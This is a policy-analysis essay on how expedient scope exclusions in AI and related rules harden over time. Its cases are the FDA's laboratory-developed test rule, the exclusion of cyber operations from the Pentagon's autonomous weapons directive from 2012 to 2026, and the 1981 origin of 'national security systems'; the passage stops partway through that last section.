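# How expedient scope exclusions in early AI rules harden into lasting category boundaries

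## What a scope exclusion is, and how to tell whether one has hardened

A scope exclusion is a clause that puts a field, an actor or an activity outside a rule, so that none of the rule's duties apply to it. Laws and official policies on artificial intelligence usually contain such clauses. Common exclusions are weapons, cyber operations, national security, scientific research, and models that a company uses only internally. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, for instance, excludes cyber operations.

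Drafters write scope exclusions for different reasons. Sometimes they have studied a field and concluded that another body of law handles it better. Sometimes they leave a field out because a ministry has threatened to block the whole text otherwise. An exclusion of this second kind can outlive the negotiation by decades, and people who read it later may take it for a considered judgement about where AI rules ought to stop. Hardening is the process by which an exclusion made for convenience comes to look like a natural or principled boundary. It is easy to misidentify because, from outside, a clause that lasted on its merits looks much like one that lasted because nobody reconsidered it.

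### An imaginary AI Testing Act

Suppose a country passes an AI Testing Act. Anyone who supplies or uses an AI system must test it for dangerous errors, publish the results and report accidents to a regulator. Four clauses settle who has to do this:

1. "AI system" means software that learns its behaviour from data.
2. The Act applies only to systems whose training took more than 10^24 arithmetic operations.
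3. Hospitals must test their systems and report accidents, but need not publish test results.
4. The Act does not apply to systems used for national defence.

A year later the regulator, short of staff, announces that for the time being it will open no cases against universities.

Suppose a toll-road company and the army each buy a copy of the same large model, which picks out vehicles in satellite photographs. The company must test, publish and report. Clause 4 is a scope exclusion because it exempts the army from these duties, even though the army's copy makes the same mistakes.

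The other provisions also let people off, but in different ways. Clause 1 is a narrow definition. A tax program with hand-written rules falls outside the Act, whoever runs it, because it is not the kind of thing the Act is about. Clause 2 sets a threshold of computing power ("compute"), and a developer whose next model crosses it comes under the Act without any change in the law. Clause 3 lifts only one duty. Hospitals remain under the Act and still report accidents, so the regulator would find out if the exemption had been a mistake. The announcement about universities is a choice not to enforce the Act against them. They still owe every duty, and the regulator can change its mind at any time. By contrast, parliament has to amend the Act to bring in the army.

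Drafters can also write an exclusion into a definition. If clause 1 read "software that learns its behaviour from data, other than software used by the armed forces", it would have the same effect as clause 4, and it makes sense to treat it as a scope exclusion too. The test is whether the text removes something that would otherwise meet the rule's own criteria.

### Expedient and principled reasons

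Drafters make an expedient exclusion mainly to get a text agreed or finished, regardless of whether the field should be regulated. A principled exclusion rests on a reason about the field itself, such as that the lawmaker has no legal authority over it or that another body of law suits it better.

One clause can have both a principled and an expedient reason behind it. The imaginary country's constitution might reserve the armed forces to a different authority, which is a principled reason, while the defence minister had also told the cabinet that the bill would fail without clause 4. It then helps to ask whether the legislature would have enacted an equally broad clause without that threat. Often the principled reason supports only a narrower exclusion. A limit on parliament's power over the army would not explain an exclusion that also exempts a defence contractor's civilian sales, so that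 extra exemption is probably the expedient part.

Four kinds of record help to tell the reasons apart, and each has a weakness:

- Drafters' own accounts are the most direct evidence, but memory flatters. An official who admits that the team ran out of time deserves more belief than one who recalls a far-sighted plan.
- Successive drafts date the clause. If it appears in the last week of negotiation with no explanation attached, expedience is the better guess, though drafters do sometimes notice a real legal problem late.
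- Recitals, the numbered paragraphs that open an EU law and give its reasons, record an official justification. Negotiators settle them along with the articles, so a recital may contain the reason everyone could sign and omit the one that moved them.
- Impact assessments, the studies that officials prepare before proposing a law, reveal whether anyone examined the field at all. An assessment that weighed the case for covering defence and advised against it would be strong evidence of principle. Silence is weaker evidence the other way, since the team may have thought the constitution had settled the matter.

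### Four signs, and how each can fail

Four signs point to hardening. They are worth having only if a clause can fail them.

1. *The clause survives revision unargued.* Lawmakers reopen the text, change other things, and nobody has to defend the exclusion. The clause fails this test if lawmakers took evidence on the excluded field and voted to keep it out, because that is a fresh decision. If nobody has reopened the text, the test gives no result.
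2. *Drafters elsewhere copy it.* Shared wording or an open citation is the best evidence. The clause fails if other drafters considered it and dropped it. Resemblance alone doesn't count either, since two legislatures under the same constitutional limit may arrive at similar clauses separately.
3. *It gains a new justification.* This takes a comparison between the reasons that defenders give now and the record at adoption. The clause fails if today's reason was already there in the first drafts.
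4. *Institutions or interests grow up around it.* Offices, budgets, product lines or careers come to depend on the clause. It fails if repeal would cost nobody much, or if the same interests were just as strong before the clause existed.

The new justification is probably the strongest of these signs, because a clause that had a sound reason from the start hardly needs another, though people sometimes discover good reasons late.

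A scope exclusion can also last for reasons other than hardening. The clause may have been right all along. If so, people with no stake in the outcome who re-examine it should keep reaching the same answer for the same reasons, and they should be willing to move the line when the facts about the field change. Or an interest group may be protecting the clause, in which case it should have visible defenders at every revision and become vulnerable once they lose influence. If the clause has hardened, people with nothing to gain should repeat the exclusion because they take it for part of what an AI rule is.

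The interest-group and hardening explanations overlap, since a clause can create the group that later defends it. The order of events therefore matters a great deal in telling whether an exclusion has hardened.

### Why a clause can outlast its reason

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson 2000) gives the best-known account of how political arrangements persist. It borrows the idea of increasing returns from economics. In a process with increasing returns, each step along a path makes another step in the same direction more likely, because switching to a once-plausible alternative keeps getting harder.

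Pierson's example is an urn that starts with one black ball and one red. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first draw is red, the share of red balls rises from a half to two thirds. By the hundredth draw, one more ball shifts the share by less than a percentage point. Each run settles into a stable ratio, but nobody can predict it beforehand, and a hundred runs would probably give a hundred different ratios. Early accidents do not cancel out, and the process may lock in a worse result than one it passed over.

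The urn is a loose model of a statute, because ministries don't choose clauses at random, but in both an early choice becomes harder to reverse over time. A company that learns in the Act's first year that clause 4 exempts its defence work may set up a defence subsidiary, hire for it, and sign ten-year contracts at prices that assume no testing. Deleting clause 4 in year ten would then cost far more than leaving it out of the first draft.

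Pierson argues that politics is more prone to this than markets are. Rules bind people who dislike them and cannot leave, politicians have short time horizons, and political institutions generally favour the status quo. Politics also has no equivalent of prices to show when a rule is working badly, and people tend to filter out information that doesn't fit what they already believe. Exclusions make a rule's failures even harder to see. The army files no accident reports under the AI Testing Act, so the regulator's statistics contain no army accidents, and anyone who consults them will find little reason to extend the Act to the army.

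Pierson also uses the theory to warn against concluding too easily that an outcome was inevitable, natural or functional. This directly challenges the idea that a lasting clause must have been a good one. But Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, observed that the concept had grown to cover almost any process where someone could find or claim increasing returns. So a clause's persistence alone is no evidence that it has hardened.

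A clause's effect can also change while its wording stays the same. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, called this drift. He was explaining why American social programmes covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced, even though their formal rules had mostly survived attempts to cut them. In the early 1990s, reformers tried to extend health coverage to make up for the declining reach of private insurance, but opponents defeated them. The gap in protection stayed open, yet a researcher who counted only new laws would have recorded no event. Clause 4 could drift in the same way. When it was written, the army had three image-recognition systems for it to cover. A decade later, the same words may cover thousands. Anyone who likes that result only has to block an update to the clause. Hacker adds that drift tends to look natural or inadvertent, and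 concedes that some of it is.

Opponents who can't remove an exclusion may instead add new rules on top of it or alongside it, which Mahoney and Thelen call layering in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*. They expect layering where defenders of the status quo have strong vetoes and the existing rule leaves little discretion to those who interpret or enforce it. An express exclusion backed by a powerful ministry fits that description, so clause 4 is more likely to be supplemented, perhaps by a voluntary testing code for the army, than repealed. The code might do some good, but it would also allow people to argue that defence already has its own rules, which nobody could have argued when parliament passed the Act.

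Mahoney and Thelen are less inclined than Pierson to think that arrangements sustain themselves. They think stability requires continuing political work by those who benefit, which makes the interest-group explanation part of the mechanism again. Their examples also show that expedient compromises do not always harden. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as a deliberately weak concession, but officials, civil rights groups and courts expanded it into the core of a strong anti-discrimination regime.

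They also report an example of an old provision serving a new purpose, from Alan Jacobs's work on US Social Security. Franklin Roosevelt wanted workers' contributions to finance the scheme so that populists could not expand it recklessly. Long after the populist threat had faded, the same provision protected the scheme against conservatives who wanted to cut it.

Classification can also harden an exclusion without anyone defending it. Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, studied medical, racial and occupational categories and found that people ordinarily stop noticing them until they break down or someone contests them. Changing an official category is slow and costly. The US government's 1997 decision to let people choose more than one race in its statistics involved a march on Washington by supporters, fierce opposition from several civil rights groups, and a cost that Bowker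 and Star conservatively put at several million dollars. People also keep using categories they don't believe in. Bowker and Star cite Allan Young's observation that psychiatrists use the language of their diagnostic manual with each other and with their accounting departments, though they frequently don't believe in its categories. A procurement form with a box marked "defence use, Act not applicable" could keep clause 4 in use in much the same way. Bowker and Star add that every category favours one point of view and silences another, which they consider unavoidable but still an ethical choice.

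Lawyers also draw inferences from what a statute lists. Under an old maxim, *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, mentioning one thing implies leaving out others. If defence is the only field on the Act's list of exclusions, a court may well infer that the Act covers the police, since parliament could have listed policing too. The same presumption of deliberate drafting protects clause 4, because a judge will normally treat express words of exclusion as the legislature's choice and has little occasion to ask whether the drafters were in a hurry. American courts sometimes go further and read re-enactment without change as approval of the settled interpretation, so a revision in which nobody mentioned the clause can become evidence that the legislature meant it.

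### A case from outside AI: laboratory-developed tests

A laboratory-developed test is a diagnostic test that a single laboratory designs and runs itself. In 1976 the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) broad power over medical devices. The agency held that these tests were devices but mostly did not apply the device rules to them. At the time, most were simple tests that local laboratories made in small numbers. By the 2020s, large commercial laboratories were selling genetic and cancer tests nationwide under the same policy, which is an example of drift in Hacker's sense.

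This began as a choice not to enforce, like the imaginary regulator's announcement about universities. FDA tried to end it with a final rule on 6 May 2024. According to the Federal Register (2025), the rule added ten words to the regulatory definition of in vitro diagnostic products: "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". The rest of the 160-page document dealt with public comments and a five-stage plan for phasing out the old policy, according to the law firm Goodwin's *FDA Finalizes Rule and Sets Course to Phase In Oversight* (2024). The rule took effect on 5 July 2024, with the first stage to begin in May 2025. FDA still planned to spare most tests already on the market from its main requirements, a sign of how hard the old policy had become to end.

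The American Clinical Laboratory Association and the Association for Molecular Pathology sued. On 31 March 2025 Judge Sean Jordan of the federal district court for the Eastern District of Texas set aside the entire rule and sent the matter back to the government. He held that "device" in the statute unambiguously means a tangible product, whereas a laboratory-developed test is a professional service that laboratory staff perform. Congress had also passed a separate law for laboratories, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. FDA had argued in its closing brief that the test systems were devices under the statute's plain meaning and that its oversight was fully consistent with the laboratory law. The judge rejected these arguments and also counted long-standing industry practice against the agency.

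The government did not appeal, as Levenson (2025) reported, and on 19 September 2025 FDA took the ten words back out. The agency's timeline, *Laboratory Developed Tests*, lists no later step. FDA had treated the gap as a policy it could withdraw, but the ruling placed the tests outside the device rules altogether. The gap now works as a scope exclusion, and closing it would take an act of Congress or a different ruling from another court.

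The case does not pass all four tests.

The exclusion clearly fails the criterion of survival without argument, at least for recent decades. Papagiannopoulos, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, ranks the regulation of these tests among the most contested questions in food and drug law. Congress had bills before it that would have settled the matter but passed none.

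The only evidence of copying so far is a forecast. Bradley, Deschauer and Ballingrud (2025), in *District Court Strikes Down FDA's LDT Rule*, expected the ruling to open the way for challenges to FDA's regulation of other "services" as devices. If courts accept the line between service and device in other cases, that would be evidence of copying.

The justification changed. The practice began with a judgement that small local tests did not much need the device rules, and it ended with a holding that the law had never covered them. Laboratories had been making that legal argument for years, but it had not been the official ground for the boundary, so the case still meets this criterion.

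The growth of interests is the clearest sign of hardening here, since an industry that had developed without device review had a great deal to lose from it. The American Society for Clinical Pathology, which had filed a brief supporting the laboratories, celebrated a "huge advocacy victory" in *Federal Judge Vacates FDA’s LDT Rule* (2025). The blood and biotherapies association AABB, in *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025), recalled joining a coalition against the rule, which it thought could burden laboratories financially, stifle innovation and compromise patient care.

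The evidence for hardening is partial, with two tests passed, one failed and one still open. Interest-group pressure explains the outcome at least as well, because the gap had energetic defenders every time FDA moved to close it, and they brought the lawsuit that won.

The explanation that the boundary was right all along is harder to judge. If Judge Jordan read the statute correctly, the tests were never devices, and FDA was wrong from the start about its own authority. But he was ruling on that authority and did not have to decide whether the tests are safe enough without FDA review, so that question stays open even if the boundary is legally correct.

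FDA's long delay probably hurt its case, which fits a path-dependence explanation, but it is not obvious that an earlier rule would have survived. On 28 June 2024, a week before the rule took effect, the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. Bradley and colleagues describe the Texas ruling as an application of that decision. Had FDA acted thirty years earlier, it would have faced friendlier courts. But Judge Jordan found the statute unambiguous, and agencies also lost under the older doctrine when the text was clear.

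## 2012 to 2026: the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons leave out cyber operations

The US Department of Defense issued its first policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, on 21 November 2012. The directive binds the department's staff and the armed services. Because it is not a statute, the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. The directive leaves out cyber operations. The official who led the drafting later explained why, so the motive is clearer than for most exclusions.

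### What the directive requires

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and attack targets without further human involvement. A semi-autonomous one attacks only targets that a person has chosen, as many homing missiles do. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) sets requirements for both, from design to use in combat.

The directive's best-known requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has lacked a clear definition, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) pointed out, and it doesn't require anyone to approve each shot. A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* went further than the text, describing the directive as maintaining that a human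 operator has always been in the loop.

The testing duties are more concrete. Developers must test hardware and software in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, and repeat the safety tests after changing the software. A system that cannot finish an attack within the time its commander intended must break off or ask the operator before continuing. Operators need controls they can understand and a clear procedure for switching functions on and off. These rules are meant to prevent "unintended engagements". According to the definition the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted in 2012, these are uses of force that damage people or objects the operators did not mean to target.

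The most demanding duty is senior review. Under the 2012 text, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve certain weapons before formal development and again before troops received them. They had to be satisfied with the test plans, the controls and a legal review. If the military need was urgent, the deputy secretary could waive everything except the legal review.

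Some weapons are exempt from the senior review but must still meet the other requirements. In 2012 the exemption covered semi-autonomous weapons; supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attack without targeting people; and autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Non-kinetic force works by something other than physical impact, and the 2012 text lists some forms of electronic attack as an example.

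It is hard to tell how much the senior review has mattered. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Developers may have kept their designs inside the exempt categories, which would be an effect of the rule, or nobody may have been building anything that needed review. Either way, the senior review that cyber systems avoided before 2019 was one that no physical weapon had gone through. Cyber systems' exclusion from the testing and design duties probably mattered more in practice during those years.

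### The clause and its drafter's explanation

The 2012 text excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations" without explanation. The phrase roughly means software and equipment that the military uses to attack, penetrate or defend computer networks.

Paul Scharre, then a Pentagon official, led the group that drafted the directive. In *Army of None* (2018), his book on autonomous weapons, he explained the omission in a chapter on autonomy in cyberspace. He and his colleagues expected that getting the bureaucracy to accept any policy on autonomy would be hard enough, and that including cyber operations would complicate the task so much that they would probably end up with no policy at all. They did not leave out autonomous cyberweapons because they thought them unimportant or uninteresting.

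This is about as direct an account of an expedient exclusion as a drafter could give. Scharre was recalling events from six years earlier, and his account is mildly flattering because he credits the drafters with seeing the problem. But he had little to gain from admitting that they left out an important field to get the rest agreed. It is still only one person's account. The department published no impact assessment with the directive, and the drafts that might show when the drafters added the clause are not public.

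His reason may also have been a good one. If he judged the bureaucracy correctly, the choice in 2012 was between a policy without cyber and no policy, and excluding cyber made it possible to have rules for every other autonomous weapon the Pentagon might build. But the exclusion was not a judgement that autonomous cyber operations need no such rules.

The sentence in the directive that excludes cyber systems also excludes unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed unmanned platforms, mines and unexploded ordnance. Most of these exclusions have an obvious reason. An unguided bomb doesn't select targets, and an unarmed drone is not a weapon. Cyber systems come first in the list, but nothing there indicates that the drafters thought them important and set them aside. A reader who assumes that every item is excluded for the same kind of reason will take the cyber exclusion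 for a technical clarification.

The clause on cyber operations is best read as a scope exclusion because it removes something that would otherwise meet the rule's own criteria, which was the test in the imaginary AI Testing Act. The directive covers "lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic, force", which includes a machine that autonomously jams a radar. The clause excludes a program that autonomously disables the same radar over a network. Excluding such programs by name suggests that the drafters thought they could otherwise count as "weapon systems", though one can argue that they don't.

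The drafters exempted some electronic attack weapons from senior review but kept them under the testing and design duties. On paper, they could have treated cyber systems the same way instead of excluding them entirely. Scharre's account suggests they didn't try because even light duties would have brought the cyber organisations into the negotiation.

Scharre linked the omission to a lack of clarity he later found when interviewing officials for the book. Brad Tousley of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, saw a role for autonomy only in defensive cyber operations. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary and several levels above Tousley, was willing to let a machine decide on a cyber counterattack, which he compared to automated missile defence on ships. Their department had no directive that settled the point.

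### The clause survives two revisions

The department first changed the directive on 8 May 2017, updating titles and references in what it described as administrative changes. The cyber clause stayed the same, but this is weak evidence that the exclusion had hardened, because nobody had reconsidered the directive's substance.

The reissue of 25 January 2023 is a better test. Michael Horowitz, the first director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, had already said publicly that the directive was under discussion in its tenth anniversary year, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) created a standing working group and incorporated the ethical principles for AI that the department had adopted in 2020. It required weapons to keep their attacks within an intended area,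 in addition to the existing limit on time. It also required a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, missions or targets changed so much that it fell outside its earlier approval.

The revised directive keeps the cyber exclusion but rewords it. It now excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", replacing "systems" with "capabilities" and dropping the phrase "for cyberspace operations". Read literally, the new exclusion may be wider, because it no longer specifies a purpose as the 2012 wording did. For example, a cyber tool built into an otherwise physical weapon is now easier to describe as excluded. But nothing public shows that the drafters wanted that result.

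Officials presented the reissue as modest. Horowitz told reporters that it made relatively minor clarifications and was "not a major policy change", as Inside Defense reported. He said in Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023) that one aim was a common understanding of the directive inside and outside the Pentagon. The department's announcement, reprinted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), described the core as unchanged and cited advances in technology among the reasons for the update. If those advances justified an update, autonomous cyber tools were an obvious candidate for discussion, but the public explanations gave no reason for leaving them out.

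Scharre's published commentary on the 2023 text does not discuss the cyber exclusion, which he had explained five years earlier. The omission may mean little, since a commentary on a revision naturally concentrates on what is new. Still, he was the person best placed to remind readers that the exclusion had been a compromise.

The 2023 list also adds a final item, autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". By the test above, this is hardly a scope exclusion, because the directive only ever applied to weapon systems. But it could still matter in practice. Militaries increasingly use software that sifts sensor data and recommends targets to a person, who then uses some other weapon. Anyone who wants to keep that software outside the directive can now cite an express clause and argue that the software is not a "weapon system".

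### Which duties have no counterpart in cyberspace

The law of war still applies to autonomous cyber operations, and so do the 2020 ethical principles when the tool uses AI. The defence secretary issued those principles in a separate memorandum that covers the department's AI capabilities generally, so the directive's cyber exclusion does not affect them. However, they are much less specific than the directive.

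| Duty under the 2023 directive | Nearest public rule for an autonomous cyber tool |
|---|---|
| Design that allows appropriate human judgment over the use of force | Ethical principles: staff exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible |
| Realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, with further testing after changes | Ethical principles: testing and assurance within defined uses, with no such detail |
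| Keeping to the intended time and area, or else stopping or asking the operator | Ethical principles: ability to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves |
| Controls that trained operators understand, with feedback on the system's status | Ethical principles: staff understand the technology and can audit its methods |
| Legal review of the weapon | Legal review of cyber capabilities intended as weapons |
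| Approval by three senior officials before development and again before fielding | None |
| New senior approval after a substantial modification | None |

The clearest gap is in senior review of the system itself. General principles cover testing and human control, but no public rule turns them into specific procedures that someone could fail to follow. Those principles did not exist before 2020, and they still don't cover tools that act autonomously by following fixed instructions rather than using AI.

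Public rules show only part of how the military governs its cyber work, because it classifies much about that work. Its cyber units may well test their tools as strictly as the directive would require, but outsiders and many people inside the department can't check.

Work gave a hypothetical example in which a machine launches a cyber counterattack that disables some system and an aeroplane crashes, although nobody had decided to bring it down. If a missile had caused the crash, the directive's provisions on unintended engagements would apply, and the missile's designers would have had to test for such failures and build in ways to stop it. The directive does not apply to a cyber tool, even one that causes the same deaths.

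The clause has also come to cover technology that didn't exist when it was drafted, much as Hacker's account of drift would predict. In *Army of None*, Mike Walker, who ran a DARPA contest for programs that find and repair software flaws automatically, doubted that software could soon write new logic to pursue a goal. He thought people would first have to invent the field of code synthesis, and he compared predicting that to predicting time travel. AI models now routinely write working software. The 2012 exclusion was broad enough to cover such systems without amendment.

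### "Cyber has its own rules", and other replies

One defence of the exclusion is that cyber operations have their own approval process, and they already had one when Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, signed the directive in November 2012. A month earlier, President Obama had signed Presidential Policy Directive 20, a classified policy on cyber operations that Edward Snowden's leaks made public the next year. It reserved decisions on operations with significant consequences to the president. The first Trump administration replaced it in 2018 with a policy that reportedly gave the defence secretary more freedom to approve operations. A drafter in November 2012 could therefore have argued, on principle, that other rules suited cyber better, but Scharre did not give that as the reason.

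This argument has a gap, however. Someone who approves an operation decides whether to attack a particular target now with the tools available. The directive covers an earlier decision, whether a tool is reliable and controllable enough to develop and field. Physical weapons need both approvals, so commanders still need authority to fire a fully tested missile. In 2023, the Department of Defense explicitly described senior approval as supplementary to the requirements of other policies. If other approvals don't exempt an autonomous drone from the directive's review, exempting an autonomous cyber tool on those grounds requires a further argument. Once a tool that works in milliseconds is running, the people who approved the operation may have no chance to correct it, so more depends on how well the tool was examined beforehand.

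Another reply is that "cyberweapon" has no agreed meaning. Scharre himself wrote that even cyber experts had not settled on one. "Autonomous" is hard to apply too, because much ordinary malware spreads without instructions and so is autonomous in a sense. A directive that covered all such software might require three of the Pentagon's most senior officials to approve minor pieces of code, and to reapprove them after frequent changes.

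The vagueness objection is serious for senior review, where a drafter would have to find a threshold, perhaps one based on the damage a tool could do. It is weaker against a duty to test a tool or to include a way of stopping it, because those duties can apply to small and large systems alike. Vagueness also hasn't stopped lawmakers elsewhere. Since 2017 a federal statute has required the department to report to Congress on its legal reviews of cyber capabilities that it intends to use as weapons, so officials must already decide which capabilities those are. The directive's drafters also thought "cyberspace systems" clear enough to exclude.

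That last point is weaker than it looks, because by 2023 the department had had ten years to work out a definition. It had good reason to take some time. A vague boundary does little harm in an exclusion, where at worst some borderline tool goes without a review, but in a duty it leaves engineers unsure whether they are breaking a rule.

### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The Trump administration reopened the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a presidential order on AI in national security, gave the secretary of war (the defence secretary) 90 days to issue an update and required annual reviews after that. The department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The stated purposes of the update and reviews include keeping up with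 AI systems' rapidly evolving capabilities and respecting the chain of command. The provision on the directive does not mention cyber operations.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. As of early December 2026, the department does not seem to have published an updated directive, so the 2023 wording is still the latest public text on cyber operations. The department may have issued an update without releasing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, which could contain new rules for autonomous cyber operations.

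The 2012 directive already required the under secretary for policy to review guidance "as necessary" in light of new technology, but it set no date, and the Pentagon didn't substantively reissue it for just over ten years. The annual review now gives officials a regular occasion to reconsider the cyber clause, but doesn't require them to, and the exclusion continues if they do nothing.

The people who pressed the Pentagon about the rewrite focused on other risks. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine veteran, wrote to the defence secretary on 12 June. Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire by autonomous weapons and by systems that recommend targets, and objected that the deadline left little time for analysis. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, he asked more than half a dozen questions,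 including one about staff for preventing civilian harm. None of the reported questions concerned cyber operations, although Gallego was a critic with no stake in excluding them. He was worried that the Pentagon would weaken the directive, so it's understandable that he defended what was already in it.

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for an update of the existing definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, went further. It proposed treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system itself, regardless of which drone or missile carries out the strike. This would greatly narrow the new exclusion for non-weapon systems, since target-selecting software would now count as a weapon. But the proposal concerns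 strikes, so the cyber exclusion would remain unless the Pentagon changed that too. Somewhat oddly, software would then be a weapon when it chose a building for a missile to hit but fall outside the directive when it attacked the building's power supply itself.

Congress has begun to write the directive's procedures into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June 2026. The Arms Control Association reported that the draft would codify the existing review process and set criteria for testing. Covered systems would have to record how they selected targets and let operators intervene or end an attack. The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses. These measures would all be useful for autonomous cyber tools, but the published account of the bill does not make clear whether it covers them, which will depend on its definitions.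 If the final law adopts the directive's scope along with its review process, only Congress could remove the exclusion of cyber operations, which the Pentagon can now delete by itself.

An existing statute shows how this can happen without a debate about cyber. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an enacted provision headed "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09". It requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives the directive's procedure. The procedure doesn't cover autonomous cyber tools, so they need no waiver and Congress receives no notice of them under this provision.

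### Has the exclusion hardened?

The exclusion of cyber operations has survived without public argument. The department revised the directive in 2023 and rewrote the clause containing the exclusion, but kept the exclusion without publicly defending it. Somebody must have considered the wording, and there may have been an internal debate. The update ordered in 2026 will be the next test, whenever its text is published.

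There is less evidence than one might expect that others copied the Pentagon's exclusion of cyber operations. States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The eleven guiding principles they adopted there in 2019 do not exclude cyber operations. They mention cybersecurity as a safeguard against people who might hack a weapon or feed it false data. The talks concentrate on physical weapons, and their focus on "lethal" systems encourages this, but this emphasis developed without the Pentagon's clause. A shared habit of picturing an autonomous weapon as a machine that moves and shoots would explain both the Pentagon's exclusion and the emphasis of the UN talks.

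AI companies generally did not copy the Pentagon's omission either. Several have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's first framework, of December 2023, included cybersecurity among its four tracked risks, and Google DeepMind's, of May 2024, also had cyber thresholds. Anthropic was a partial exception. Its October 2024 policy set formal thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for autonomous AI research, but only listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate. This partly resembles the Pentagon's omission, but Anthropic wrote down that the question was open, which the Pentagon has never done in its directive.

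The clause excluding cyber operations has so far lasted without any new justification on record. Officials who explained the 2023 text did not claim that cyber operations fall naturally outside a policy on autonomous weapons, or that the approval process for cyber operations makes the directive unnecessary. A future defender of the clause may well use these arguments.

For institutions, the order of events is evidence against hardening. US Cyber Command began work in 2010, two years before the directive, and Scharre's group presumably wanted the exclusion partly to avoid negotiating with a separate cyber bureaucracy. The division between cyber and other weapons therefore led to the clause, at least in part, rather than resulting from it.

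A new military command may also come to depend on the exclusion of cyber operations. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that planners want it to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission, to lead in "autonomous warfare" by building and sustaining "unmanned capabilities", does not mention cyber operations. The command does not yet have a commander, and its effects can only be forecast. If its staff, budget and doctrine all treat autonomy as a property of drones, a later official who wants to bring cyber tools under the directive could find that the command has no cyber expertise and that the military's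 cyber organisation has no experience with the directive.

Only one of the four signs is clearly present, fewer than Scharre's clear admission might suggest. An interest group could be protecting the clause in private, but nobody has had to defend it in public. There is also little evidence that the boundary was right all along, because nobody without a stake in it has published a re-examination that reached that conclusion. Inertia fits the record best. The drafters set a hard problem aside in 2012, and the people who later reopened or criticised the directive worked on the problems that were still in the text.

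## 2020 to 2026: US civilian AI rules adopt a line drawn in 1981

Since 2020, presidents and budget officials of both parties have excluded "national security systems" from their rules for the US government's own use of AI. Congress wrote most of the legal definition of that category in 1981 so that the Defense Department could buy some of its computers faster.

### A purchasing exemption becomes a definition

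Under the Brooks Act of 1965, a civilian agency, the General Services Administration (GSA), supervised how federal agencies bought and leased computers. In December 1981 Congress exempted some defence purchases through a provision known as the Warner Amendment, after Senator John Warner. It covered computer equipment and services for:

1. intelligence work;
2. cryptology (making and breaking codes) for national security;
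3. command and control of military forces;
4. equipment that forms an integral part of a weapon;
5. anything else "critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions", except routine business uses such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management.

Congress feared that delays from GSA oversight would harm national security, according to the Federal Circuit's *Electronic Systems Associates, Inc., Appellant, v. the United States, Appellee* (1990). That concern was specific to the excluded field, so the exclusion was at least arguably principled as a purchasing rule. But purchasing delays have no bearing on whether a computer system might make mistakes that hurt people.

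Even as a purchasing rule, the exemption had a weak record. Representative Jack Brooks, for whom the older Brooks Act is named, asked GAO, Congress's auditor, to examine it. GAO's *Agreement Needed on DOD Guidelines For Exempting Certain ADP Equipment* (1982) found the Pentagon's guidelines for the fifth category very broad and perhaps open to abuse, since they covered mapping, ports and military communications. Three defence agencies with highly sensitive computing, including the National Security Agency, told the Pentagon that they would keep using the old procedures. GAO's *ADP Procurement* (1986) counted 141 purchases under the amendment and concluded that the amendment had not shortened the time the Pentagon took to buy computers. That same year, Congress wrote the exemption into the Brooks Act itself, as the GSBCA, the board that heard losing bidders' protests, later noted.

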